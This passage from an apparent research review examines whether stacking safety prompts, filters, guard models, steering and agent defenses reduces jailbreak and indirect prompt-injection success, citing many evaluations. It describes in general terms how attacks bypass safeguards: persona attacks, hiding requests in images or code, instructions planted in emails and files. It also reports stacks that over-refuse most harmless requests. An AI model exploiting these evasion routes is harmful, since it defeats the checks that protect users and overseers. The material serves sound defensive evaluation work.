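Failure-First tested whether a safety prompt can raise the attack success rate (ASR), using very small samples. The three safety prompts in its Report 174, from March 2026, were a one-line instruction, a set of five rules and a description of common attacks. According to a Failure-First legal memo, the one-line instruction and the five rules each cut the ASR of Nemotron 9B by 30 points but left that of the larger Nemotron 30B at 80%. One attack that used emotional pressure failed on all three models tested without a safety prompt but succeeded on one of them when the prompt described common attacks. Failure-First presented this single response as a case of a safeguard causing harm, but noted that it needed replication. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

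The larger problem was that the group had graded the responses by keyword, and those grades agreed with a language model's barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.126). A later report, Failure-First's Report 314, gave results from the group's other grading method, FLIP, apparently for the same runs. Under FLIP, the five rules raised the ASR on Nemotron 9B from 20% to 30%, whereas keyword grading had shown a 30-point fall. With ten runs per arm, the 10-point rise is one extra harmful response. On another model, StepFun 3.5, the same prompt lowered the ASR from 25% to 10%.

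The group then tried the five rules on three larger models, using six attacks that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. All six asked for the same moderately harmful information. Failure-First first published results for Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and Failure-First's Report 321 added GLM-5. Report 328, also from Failure-First, regraded all three. The table gives the number of successful attacks without and with the five rules, and the p-values that follow from these counts:

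| Model | First grading | p | Regraded | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 of 6, then 2 of 6 | 0.24 | 6 of 6, then 3 of 6 | 0.18 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 3 of 6, then 3 of 6 | 1.00 | 5 of 6, then 3 of 6 | 0.55 |
| GLM-5 | 4 of 6, then 5 of 6 | 1.00 | 4 of 6, then 6 of 6 | 0.45 |

These are two-sided p-values from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven. In the regraded GLM-5 result, two of the 12 attacks failed, both in the group without the rules. There are 66 ways to choose which two fail. Both are in the group without the rules in 15 of these, and both are in the group with the rules in another 15, so the p-value is 30 ÷ 66, or about 0.45. For Qwen 3.5 under the first grading, the same calculation gives 192 ÷ 792, or about 0.24.

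On GLM-5, four of six attacks succeeded without the rules and all six succeeded with them. A difference this large would turn up nearly half the time even if the rules had no effect. The experiment could not have shown statistically significant harm on this model, because even the maximum of six successes was too close to the original four. Each attack ran in both conditions, so an evaluator could instead count only the attacks whose outcome changed. Two changed, both for the worse, but two changes would go in the same direction half the time if the rules had no effect.

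To explain the first results, Failure-First suggested that Nemotron gave more weight to the attack because it came last, while Qwen gave more weight to the safety rules because they came first. But regrading showed that Nemotron did respond to the rules, with its ASR falling by 33 points. For GLM-5, the group proposed that the description of harmful content in the safety rules prompted the model to produce some. This is possible, but the experiment didn't test it. One way to test it would be to replace the rules with text of the same length that mentions the same dangers without forbidding anything. If the ASR rose as much as it did with the rules, mentioning the dangers would be the likely cause.

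In April 2026, Failure-First's *New Models, Same Vulnerabilities* withdrew the claim that some defenses raise attack success by about 10 points. The difference disappeared (p = 1.0) after the group graded more runs with the better method. The post attributes the earlier result to keyword grading, which had mistaken hedged but helpful wording for signs that a defense was working. It doesn't name the model, but the size of the effect matches Nemotron 9B. The explanation doesn't fully fit that model's results, because Report 314 had described them as coming from the better method. The original counts of two successes in ten and three in ten also give a p-value of 1.0, so the claim never had statistical support.

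The retraction doesn't mention the GLM-5 result, which is still a difference of only two responses. Report 328 calls for at least 20 runs per arm to check it. The post keeps one finding about safety prompts, a 40-point drop in ASR on Qwen 3.5 (p = 0.004). So in the group's best-supported result on this question, the safeguard worked.

### Opposite effects in Japanese and English

Fukui's experiment with groups of AI agents had more runs and showed a clearer reversal. In each simulation, ten agents with different personalities lived in a residential facility, where an authority figure's demands grew more coercive over 15 turns. Fukui gave a safety prompt of about 200 tokens to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the agents. The prompt told them to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. It was in English even when the agents spoke Japanese. Fukui tested each percentage 15 times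 in each language, for 150 runs in all.

The outcome was an index of "collective pathology", on which higher scores are worse. A program searched for keywords and markers to find the share of utterances containing private thoughts, sexual content or protective language. The index adds the standardized scores for private thoughts and sexual content, then subtracts the one for protective language.

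| Agents with the safety prompt | Average index, Japanese | Average index, English |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.521 | 1.270 |
| 20% | −0.344 | 0.319 |
| 50% | 0.199 | 0.104 |
| 80% | 0.250 | −0.390 |
| All | 1.001 | −1.218 |

The effect size of +0.771 that Failure-First cited for Japanese is Hedges' g, the difference between the "all" and "none" conditions in standard deviations. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.064 to 1.923. In English, g was −1.844 (−3.238 to −1.060). The safety prompt made the index worse in Japanese and much better in English.

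The scores rise at every step in Japanese and fall at every step in English. Fukui tested for a curve by adding a squared term to the regression, but it didn't significantly improve the fit in either language (F = 0.94 for Japanese and 0.22 for English). A small pilot in Japanese had suggested both a non-monotonic pattern and a threshold, but the main experiment confirmed neither.

The prompt's effect reverses direction between languages, so it depends on the language. If there were a turning point, the effect would change direction within one language as more agents received the prompt, and the best number of prompted agents would be somewhere between zero and ten. On this index, the best number is zero in Japanese and ten in English. An evaluator who tested smaller numbers of prompted agents in English and larger numbers in Japanese would see the scores fall and then rise, and could mistake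 this for a turning point even though neither language has one.

Fukui attributes the reversal to the kind of protective language the agents used. In Japanese, about 89% of it appealed to group harmony, with or without the safety prompt, compared with 41% in English. English-speaking agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change of procedure. Fukui argues that calls for harmony let the coercion continue because they don't challenge anyone's behavior.

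The index may also exaggerate the harm because it counts private thoughts as a bad sign, although an agent might use them to work out how to resist. When the authority figure demanded silence near the end of the simulation, Japanese-speaking agents refused 52% of the time if none had the safety prompt and 74% if all did. An evaluator who measured only refusals at that point would have concluded that the prompt helped. When Fukui repeated the comparison on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and a Qwen 3 model, the prompt helped in English across the models, but whether it did harm in Japanese depended on the model.

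## Adding filters and layering defenses

Filters are easy to stack because a developer can add one without changing the model. If filters can only block responses, adding another can't raise the attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of responses, however many are already in place. Suppose a tester has saved a model's responses to 1,000 attack prompts, and 120 of the responses are harmful. The system releases a response only if every filter passes it. If the existing filters stop 80 of the harmful responses, 40 get through and the ASR is 4%. Another filter might stop some of those 40, but it can't release any of the 80.

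In symbols, let h be 1 if a response is harmful and 0 if not, and let each f be 1 if that filter passes the exchange and 0 if it blocks it. An attack succeeds when

h × f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N = 1

For a fixed set of prompts and responses, adding a blocking filter can't increase the number of harmful responses that get through, because a filter can only block a response or let it pass. This holds however many filters are already in place. For the same reason, a new filter can't reduce over-refusal.

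The argument fails if a component rewrites text. A paraphrasing step changes what the model and later filters receive, so the saved responses no longer apply. The argument also fails if a filter passes flagged requests to another model, as the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5.1 usually does, because the second model could give a harmful answer where the first would have refused.

Real attackers have limited time, and they can also learn from a filter, because seeing which attempts it blocks might lead them to a better prompt sooner. The filter can't help an attacker who already knows the best prompts, since any prompt that beats the filtered system would have worked without the filter too.

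Developers can cancel the benefit of adding filters by loosening thresholds to keep over-refusal constant. If seven filters each refuse 1% of harmless requests independently, together they refuse 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%. To keep the total at 1%, each filter could refuse only about 0.14%. Suppose a single filter refuses 1% of harmless requests and misses 10% of attacks. A developer adds a second and loosens both, so that each refuses 0.5% of harmless requests but misses 35% of attacks. Even if the filters fail independently, about 12% of attacks get past both, so the attack success rate has risen from 10%. An evaluator who recorded only the number of filters would attribute the rise to the second filter, when the looser thresholds caused it.

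### How much a second filter helps

The benefit of a second filter depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that succeed against each filter alone, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. If both filters check the same inputs, the share that beats both is

ASR = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.1, the first term is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. Independent filters (ρ = 0) therefore let through 2% of attacks. At ρ = 0.5, they let through 0.02 + 0.06, or 8%, which is only slightly better than the second filter alone. The correlation can't exceed about 0.67 in this example, because at that point every attack that gets past the second filter also gets past the first. The ASR is then 10%, the same as with the second filter alone, so correlated failures can cancel the benefit of adding a filter but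 can't raise the ASR.

Luo and Han measured how much extra filters help on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The table gives the average percentage by which the best set of each size reduced the ASR of five attacks:

| Filters | Best set that checks requests | Best set that checks responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 87.6% |

Each set in the table adds one filter to the set above it. The published results allow 38 comparisons between sets that differ by one filter, including the six in the table, and the larger set reduced the ASR more in all 38. Given the blocking-filter argument, this was almost certain, so the informative part is the size of the gains. If the four request filters had failed independently, they would have left roughly 2% of the original ASR. They left 4.6%, which suggests that their failures overlap, but not much.

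### Whether safeguards share blind spots

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, which they chose because attacks often succeed on it, and repeated the tests on Llama 2 7B. Five of the safeguards only block: a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify requests and responses as safe or unsafe; two probes that read the protected model's internal activity; and two filters that detect unnatural text. The other two change what the model writes: a system prompt that encourages refusal, and an aggregator that sends the model four slightly garbled copies of each request and returns a response from the majority, whether the majority refused or complied.

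They separated three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Whether two safeguards fail on the same harmful requests | Writes a different prompt to beat each safeguard |
| Whether two safeguards fail on the same prompts | Sends one prompt to both |
| How often the assembled stack fails | Attacks all the safeguards at once |

To use the formula for two filters, we need to know how their failures correlate on the same prompts. Knowing that attackers can get the same dangerous answer past either filter isn't enough, because the prompt that gets past one might not get past the other.

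When the attacker wrote a separate prompt for each safeguard, successes against pairs of safeguards had a correlation of 0.488 to 0.646, excluding pairs with the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar correlation, 0.620 on average, when they ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards. Only five of the 21 pairs exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, and the baseline itself varied between 0.564 and 0.658. Most of the correlation therefore seems to arise because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, not because the safeguards share a large weakness. Adjusting for the difficulty of the requests removed 71% of the correlation.

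So the experiment gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a particular weakness. Their failures still aren't independent, so multiplying their separate failure rates would overestimate the protection they provide together.

Two of the seven safeguards blocked none of the 800 attack prompts, so their outcomes had a correlation of exactly 1 with the outcomes on the same prompts without a safeguard. Four of the seven left the model's response unchanged on nearly all of the prompts. A safeguard can also block many prompts but prevent few successful attacks. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965).

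### Attacking the whole stack

The guard model accounted for most of the Vicuna stack's protection, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the model with only the other six safeguards in place. They predicted an ASR of 47.3% by counting the requests on which all six had failed separately, but the measured rate was 57.3%. This was still lower than the 64.7% for the best of the six alone and the 74% for the unprotected model. The prediction was also too low on Llama 2, at 1.3% against a measured 6.3%.

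They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than the stronger safeguard alone. The pairs did worse by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points, but with 300 attempts each, differences that small could easily be due to chance. With all seven safeguards, attacks on Vicuna succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone.

Those results come from a search that combines stock sentences with the harmful request. The researchers then tried a different attack, in which a language model reads the reply and rewrites its own prompt. It tested about 24 candidate prompts per request instead of 720, so its success rate was lower against nearly everything:

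| Safeguard on Vicuna | ASR, sentence search | ASR, rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard model is by far the best safeguard against the first attack, the sentence search, but prevents very little of the second, where the system prompt works best. A developer who tested only the sentence search would keep the guard model and drop the system prompt as useless, losing the best protection against the second attack. This is a good reason to use several safeguards, and an evaluation with a single attack would not reveal it.

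The attack success rate was 75% with the system prompt and 74% with no safeguard, but this difference isn't evidence that the system prompt helps attackers. Each search against a safeguard started from the prompts already found for the unprotected model and then continued, so it had more chances to succeed.

### What extra layers cost in harmless requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of four of the filters so that each would block 1% of ordinary instructions. But one probe blocked 26% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The estimate of 6.8% for seven filters therefore depends on the assumption that the 1% rate applies to the requests users actually send.

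The full stack refused 83 of 100 of these harmless requests, while the unprotected model refused eight. Sixty were refused by at least one safeguard used alone, so the stack would naturally be expected to refuse 60%. If the safeguards had refused independently, the figure would have been 81%. The stack refused 23 requests that no safeguard refused alone, which could not happen if the safeguards were only filters blocking the same fixed text. The researchers attribute the extra refusals to the system prompt and the aggregator, which changed what the model wrote and what the other safeguards examined. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench.

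Other stacks are much less costly. Luo and Han tested three on small, fairly recent models and measured false refusals with the harmless questions in XSTest:

| Stack | ASR reduction, GPT-5.4 mini | False refusals | ASR reduction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two request filters | 90.4% | 1.2% | 84.8% | 1.2% |
| Two request filters and two response filters | 92.3% | 8.0% | 96.1% | 7.2% |
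| The same four, plus a third response filter and a safety reminder | 100.0% | 7.6% | 96.3% | 8.0% |

The two-filter stack uses a different pair of request filters, but the six-component stack contains the four-component one. Adding the last two components further reduced the attack success rate on both models and barely changed false refusals. Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded on unprotected models and didn't adapt them to the filters, so an attacker who could study these stacks would probably do better.

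### Components that rewrite text

Luo and Han tested combinations of defenses that add text to the user's request. In the only triple they reported, adding a third defense to a pair increased the reduction in ASR from 21.9% to 27.6%. The same pair in the opposite order cut the ASR by 30.5% without the third defense, the most of any pair and more than any single defense. Because the order differs, the triple's smaller reduction doesn't show that protection peaks at two defenses. Luo and Han did not report a result for adding the third defense to the better-ordered pair.

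The aggregator from the seven-safeguard stack may have made Llama 2 less safe, although it reduced the success rate of one set of attack prompts on Vicuna from 76% to 54%. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it on Llama 2 with 100 prompts optimized against the aggregator, and 53 succeeded, compared with 42 without it. The difference could be chance (p = 0.09), and it almost disappeared on prompts optimized against the unprotected model. Harm is still plausible because of how the aggregator works. It garbles copies of a prompt to break the attack, so that most copies get a refusal. If garbling instead breaks the model's tendency to refuse, most copies get a harmful answer and the aggregator returns one of them.

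*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rewriting step and an additional check in the same experiment. Attackers can hide a harmful request from a filter by putting it in an image or expressing it in code or mathematical notation. In the first arrangement, a guard model checks the original request. In the second, it checks a version that has been transcribed and decoded into plain language. In the third, it checks both the decoded version and the text from before decoding, and blocks the request if either looks harmful. The researchers tested each arrangement with five guards on two small models that accept images, making 30 combinations. They counted a harmful request as successful if any of 11 disguises worked.

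These are the results for two of the guards on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which had an ASR of 89% and refused 25.8% of harmless requests with no guard:

| What the guard checks | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | Over-refusal | ASR, WildGuard | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 66% | 29.0% | 77% | 48.2% |
| The decoded request | 78% | 33.2% | 68% | 62.3% |
| The decoded request and the text before decoding | 49% | 35.5% | 43% | 83.3% |

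Adding the decoder raised the attack success rate by 12 points with Llama Guard 3. The guard blocked 94% of harmful requests disguised as code, but only 21% after the decoder turned them into prose. The rise isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, although Zhang and colleagues saw it again on 100 new requests. The attack success rate barely changed on InternVL3 8B, the other model.

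Checking both versions lowered the ASR for all five guards on both models, as expected from the blocking-filter argument, because the extra check can only block more requests. With Llama Guard 3, the ASR rises and then falls, the reverse of the pattern in the polypharmacy hypothesis. This happens because of what each step does, not the number of steps.

The extra check increased over-refusal in all ten cases. None of the 30 combinations had an ASR of 40% or less while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests. Those cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, since Llama Guard 3 on Qwen had an ASR of 49% and refused 35.5% of harmless requests, and InternVL3 refused 59.8% of them with no guard. Changing the guards' thresholds reduced either ASR or over-refusal but increased the other. In a further test with one guard and one model, the researchers added a defense that paraphrases the request several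 times and takes a vote. The ASR fell to 30%, lower than in any of the 30 combinations, but the system refused 84% of harmless requests, so it was hardly usable.

### Stacks around an agent

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, passes text through many steps, so its defenses have more chances to interfere with one another. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 defenses against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the agent reads. The researchers tested the agent with no defense, with five stacks of four defenses, and with every smaller stack contained in those five, for a total of 66 versions. They ran each version on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 40 ordinary tasks and 240 attacks. The ASR here is the share of runs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

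Because they published the result for every version, it is possible to check what happened each time a stack gained one defense. The averages and counts below are calculated from those results:

| Defenses in the stack | Versions tested | Average ASR | Average share of ordinary tasks completed | Additions that raised the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13.3% | 80% | – |
| 1 | 13 | 8.2% | 72% | 1 of 13 |
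| 2 | 27 | 4.2% | 58% | 12 of 54 |
| 3 | 20 | 3.0% | 43% | 16 of 60 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.9% | 29% | 4 of 20 |

The average attack success rate (ASR) falls with each step up in the number of defenses. Of the 147 additions, 86 lowered the ASR, 28 left it unchanged and 33 raised it. In 17 of those 33, the rise came from only one or two attacks out of 240. Harmful additions were no more common at the fourth defense than at the second, though under the polypharmacy hypothesis they should become more common as the stack grows. However, four defenses may be too few to reach a turning point. Also, part of the fall in ASR is because an agent that can't complete its task often can't carry out the attacker's instructions either.

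Some individual sequences do look like a turning point. This is the clearest:

| Defenses | ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Markers around outside content | 11.2% | 92.5% |
| Markers and a restriction on which tools the agent can use | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| The same, plus a cleaner that deletes command-like text | 3.3% | 50.0% |
| The same, plus a check that runs the model several times | 5.0% | 57.5% |

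One attack succeeded against the stack of two, eight against the stack of three and 12 against the stack of four. If the runs were independent, Fisher's exact test would give p-values of about 0.04 and 0.003 for the stacks of three and four, each compared with the stack of two. Those values exaggerate the evidence, because anyone searching 66 results for a rise will find one.

Chen and colleagues got better evidence of what went wrong by repairing the stack. The cleaner had been deleting the markers that identified outside content for the model. When they made it leave the markers in place, the attack success rate (ASR) of the three-defense stack fell from 3.3% to zero. All three defenses were still in force, so the number of defenses was not the problem. The conflict also depends on the rest of the stack, since adding the same cleaner to the markers alone had lowered the ASR from 11.2% to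 2.1%.

Damage to ordinary tasks was far more common. The worst stack had an ASR of zero but completed only two of 40 tasks. The researchers examined the 38 failures and attributed six to a single defense and 30 to interactions between defenses. The other two were unclear. They then traced failures in several stacks and found three recurring causes:

- **Lost information.** A paraphrasing defense reworded a message that the user wanted the agent to post exactly.
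- **The wrong order.** One defense added markers to a seven-character title, which made it long enough for the cleaner to process. The cleaner then deleted the word "Help" from "Help me" because it looked like an instruction.
- **Too broad a scope.** A defense added a marker to a file's ID number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist.

Keeping a record of where cleaned text came from raised the worst stack's task completion rate from 5% to 35%, while the attack success rate stayed at zero. The drop in completion was also partly specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash, since Qwen-Max completed 47.5% of tasks with the same four defenses and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 50%.

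The ASR was no longer zero when attacks were written for the stack. Chen and colleagues tailored 100 attacks to the worst stack and 100 to the pair of markers and tool restriction, and eight of each 100 succeeded. They also let a language model revise its attacks after seeing which earlier ones the defenses had stopped. With at most five tries per task, it succeeded on one of ten tasks against each stack. Against these attackers, the four defenses gave no measurable advantage over the two, despite making the agent much less useful.

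### Steering a model too hard

Some safeguards act on the model's internal activations while it writes. Steering pushes the activations toward those associated with safe responses, and the strength of the push is its dose. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, varied this strength at different layers of three open models. They tested each setting on 500 harmful prompts, drawn from three kinds of attack, and 200 harmless ones. The table shows the ASR for one steering method at four of the layers:

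| Model and layer | No steering | Strength 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 39.6% | 30.6% | 26.6% | 26.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 38.5% | 36.8% | 35.6% | 35.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, layer 24 | 32.0% | 37.2% | 37.6% | 41.2% | 48.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, layer 31 | 32.0% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 21.8% | 17.2% |

At layer 8 of Llama, the attack success rate falls and then rises by 21 points as steering gets stronger, far more than chance variation among 500 prompts would explain. This curve is more clearly non-monotonic than any from the experiments with safety training or system prompts. However, it shows only the effect of varying one intervention's strength, and the pattern isn't general. Steering helped at every strength in two of the other rows and did harm at every strength in the third. Over-refusal at layer 8 also fell, from 17.5% without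 steering to 10.0% at the highest strength, so the strongest steering seems to have made the model less likely to refuse in general. The sweep used brief training on only 256 pairs of responses, and the turning point might change with longer training.

Guan and colleagues also compared steering with blocking on the same model. They used a probe to flag suspicious responses from a steered version of Qwen 2.5 14B whose ASR had risen to 63.9% after further training on harmless data. Replacing the flagged responses with a refusal cut the ASR to 5.6% and raised over-refusal from 11.6% to 12.8%. Regenerating them with stronger steering instead gave inconsistent results and raised the ASR at some alarm thresholds.

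## What large comparisons of models show

Experiments that add safeguards one at a time are usually small. The main large comparisons contain thousands of responses from dozens of models, but the testers neither varied the number of safeguards on the same model nor recorded how many each model had. The results therefore can't reveal a turning point as safeguards are added. They can show that one model is easier to attack than another, but not whether a fourth or tenth safeguard caused the difference.

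### What the comparisons tested

Failure-First has the corpus with the most models. By mid-2026, it reported 142,307 adversarial prompts, 258 models and 140,794 graded results. The models can't all have answered every prompt, because that would have produced about 36.7 million results, and the corpus contains 0.4% of that number.

*The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026) gives the fullest account of the corpus, which in March covered 231 models and contained 135,305 results. A language model graded 53,831 of the results. The rest rely on the group's keyword grading, which is unreliable.

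Wedd compared providers using only results graded by a language model, and left out models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. With partial answers counted as successes, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 11.0% for Anthropic to 61.1% for Liquid. These averages depend heavily on which models and prompts are in the corpus. OpenAI's average was 38.3%, although none of 64 standard attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded. Meta seems to appear under two provider names, with rates of 45.5% and 53.3%.

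Stanford's *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, gives every model the same tests. It began with 24 models and five existing tests. One test has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. The other four have 39,832 prompts in total, and a language model scores the answers. For 13 of the 24 models, neither the developer nor the creators of the tests had published results on any of the five. HELM now has results for 81 models on the XSTest questions by Röttger and colleagues.

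Many standard tests send one message and grade one response. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, criticize this approach and cite as an example AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons with more than 43,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. For the technology company Cisco, they tested 15 proprietary models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also attacked it in conversations where the attacker could adapt. They calculated attack success rates (ASRs) from labels that Cisco's testing process had already assigned, and did not recheck those labels.

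Two other comparisons publish broader scores. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* covers more than 50 models on Phare, a benchmark that tests for bias, misinformation and hallucination as well as resistance to attacks. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index that covers 56 models and combines five tests. The index averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Like other combined scores, it can get worse without any rise in harm, for example when a model answers fewer harmless requests.

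The comparisons with the most attacks are competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. The security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models, which acted as agents in 44 scenarios. An automated judge assessed the attacks first, and human experts reviewed appeals. Gray Swan (2025) published the results for each model.

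*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply had concealed the action. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for current models, including those from a November 2026 competition.

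| Comparison | Models | Prompts or attacks | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang, single prompts | 15 | 30,090 | 2.19%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.91%, Nova Micro |
| Conley and Chang, conversations | 15 | 6,986 | 7.89%, Nova 2 Lite | 88.30%, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | 22 | About 1.8 million | 1.47%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 6.49%, Llama 3.3 70B |
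| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | 271,588 | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | 24 | 5.7 million | 0.3%, GPT-6.1 Terra | 11.4%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |

Pooling these results would be a mistake because the same model's attack success rate (ASR) varies between tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0.5% in the competition held by Dziemian and colleagues, 2.19% in Cisco's single-prompt tests and 11.16% in Cisco's multi-turn tests. Figures for the same competition can also be inconsistent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall ASR of 12.7%, almost twice the highest rate that Gray Swan published for any single model, so the two must use different denominators.

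### What the comparisons record about safeguards

| Comparison | Information about the safeguards on each model |
|---|---|
| Failure-First corpus | Whether someone had deliberately removed the safety training; also a 120-run test of three safety prompts |
| HELM Safety | No system prompt for the XSTest questions; nothing on the number of safeguards |
| Phare | None; the analysis sorts models by developer, release date, size, reasoning and user preference |
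| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | No safety classifiers on open-weight models; proprietary models tested through the developer's own service |
| Cisco | System prompts and content filters outside the scope of the test |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Instructions and policies for each scenario, but no list of the safeguards on each model |
| Dziemian and colleagues | One model trained to resist prompt injection; no list for the others |

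The table contains no counts of interventions. Artificial Analysis comes closest to recording filters, because its article has a section on whether refusals came from the API or from the model. An API refusal shows that a filter was active, but not how many filters the service uses.

The Failure-First corpus does contain one large contrast in safety training. Wedd compared official versions of models with versions that other people had fine-tuned or distilled, using 24,477 graded results from 50 models. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama models had ASRs of 25% to 65%, while every Llama version from a third party had an ASR of 100%. If the later training erased Meta's safety training, this comparison shows that the safety training helped. But comparing two levels of safety training can't reveal a turning point, because that takes at least three levels. The 120-run test can't reveal one either,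 because none of its runs combined safety prompts.

Dziemian and colleagues included Meta's SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, in their competition, but not the Llama model it was based on. Adding that model would have let them estimate the effect of the training. Gray Swan's tracker now lists a result for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", which is presumably a version that the company has hardened. If so, comparing it with the ordinary version would show the effect of that hardening.

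*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the attacks in its introduction as affecting models "regardless of size, capability, or defense strategies". Its analysis of what might influence robustness covers capability, computing power and release date. It doesn't compare models with different defenses, so it doesn't test the claim about defense strategies.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a newer ranking, is explicitly about safeguards. The research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up of defenses that developers already use. But even with a complete list of each model's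 defenses, there would be only four models to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

### Size, ability and reasoning

The comparisons do record other properties of models, and several researchers have checked whether these go with safety. The correlations are mostly weak:

| Comparison | Property | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-First corpus | Number of parameters | r = −0.140 with ASR across 24 models; not significant |
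| Phare | Release date | Newer models generally safer; R² = 0.27 |
| Phare | Ratings by users in LM Arena | Higher-rated models generally safer; R² = 0.30 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Score on a science test | r = −0.31 with ASR across 13 models; p = 0.3 |

R² is the share of the variation that a trend line accounts for, so release date and user ratings each leave about 70% of the variation in Phare scores unexplained. The results from Wedd and Dziemian and colleagues don't rule out a moderate relationship, because they cover few models. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 with 13 models, or about 0.40 with 24.

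Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Similarly, in the 2025 competition, attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-4.5 (2.58%) than against GPT-4o (2.41%), although *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes GPT-4.5 as ten times the size of GPT-4o.

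Reasoning, where a model works through a problem before it answers, has had very different effects on different models. When Conley and Chang turned it on in Grok 4.1 Fast, the ASR fell from 34.15% to 23.98% on single prompts and from 88.30% to 43.47% in conversations. In the 2025 competition, reasoning lowered the ASR of Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 1.61% to 1.47%. The ASR of OpenAI's o3-mini rose slightly, from 4.23% to 4.75%, when it reasoned for longer. Among the models on Phare, Giskard found no statistically significant difference in overall safety between those that reason and those that don't.

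Wedd's results point the other way. Wedd looked at cases where a model's written reasoning identified a request as harmful. Models built for reasoning still complied 69.7% of the time, compared with 39.0% for other models. This doesn't contradict the Grok result, because Wedd compared different models and looked at only these cases.

The Grok result is the closest of these comparisons to a controlled experiment, because Conley and Chang changed only the reasoning setting and kept the test the same. But reasoning is a general ability that users pay for, not a safeguard that xAI added to reduce harm. The setting also has only two positions, so the result can't show a curve that falls and then rises.

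### Harm that rises and falls with model size

Some results are non-monotonic in model size, and it would be easy to mistake them for support for the polypharmacy hypothesis. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, tested 46 models from 13 families. For the open models, they used access to each model's internals to optimize attacks against it, turned the results back into ordinary text and sent that text to the same model. An automated judge then decided which responses were unsafe. Within three groups of models, the ASR was highest at an intermediate size:

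| Models | Size with the highest ASR |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion parameters |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 billion parameters |
| Gemma | 12 billion parameters |

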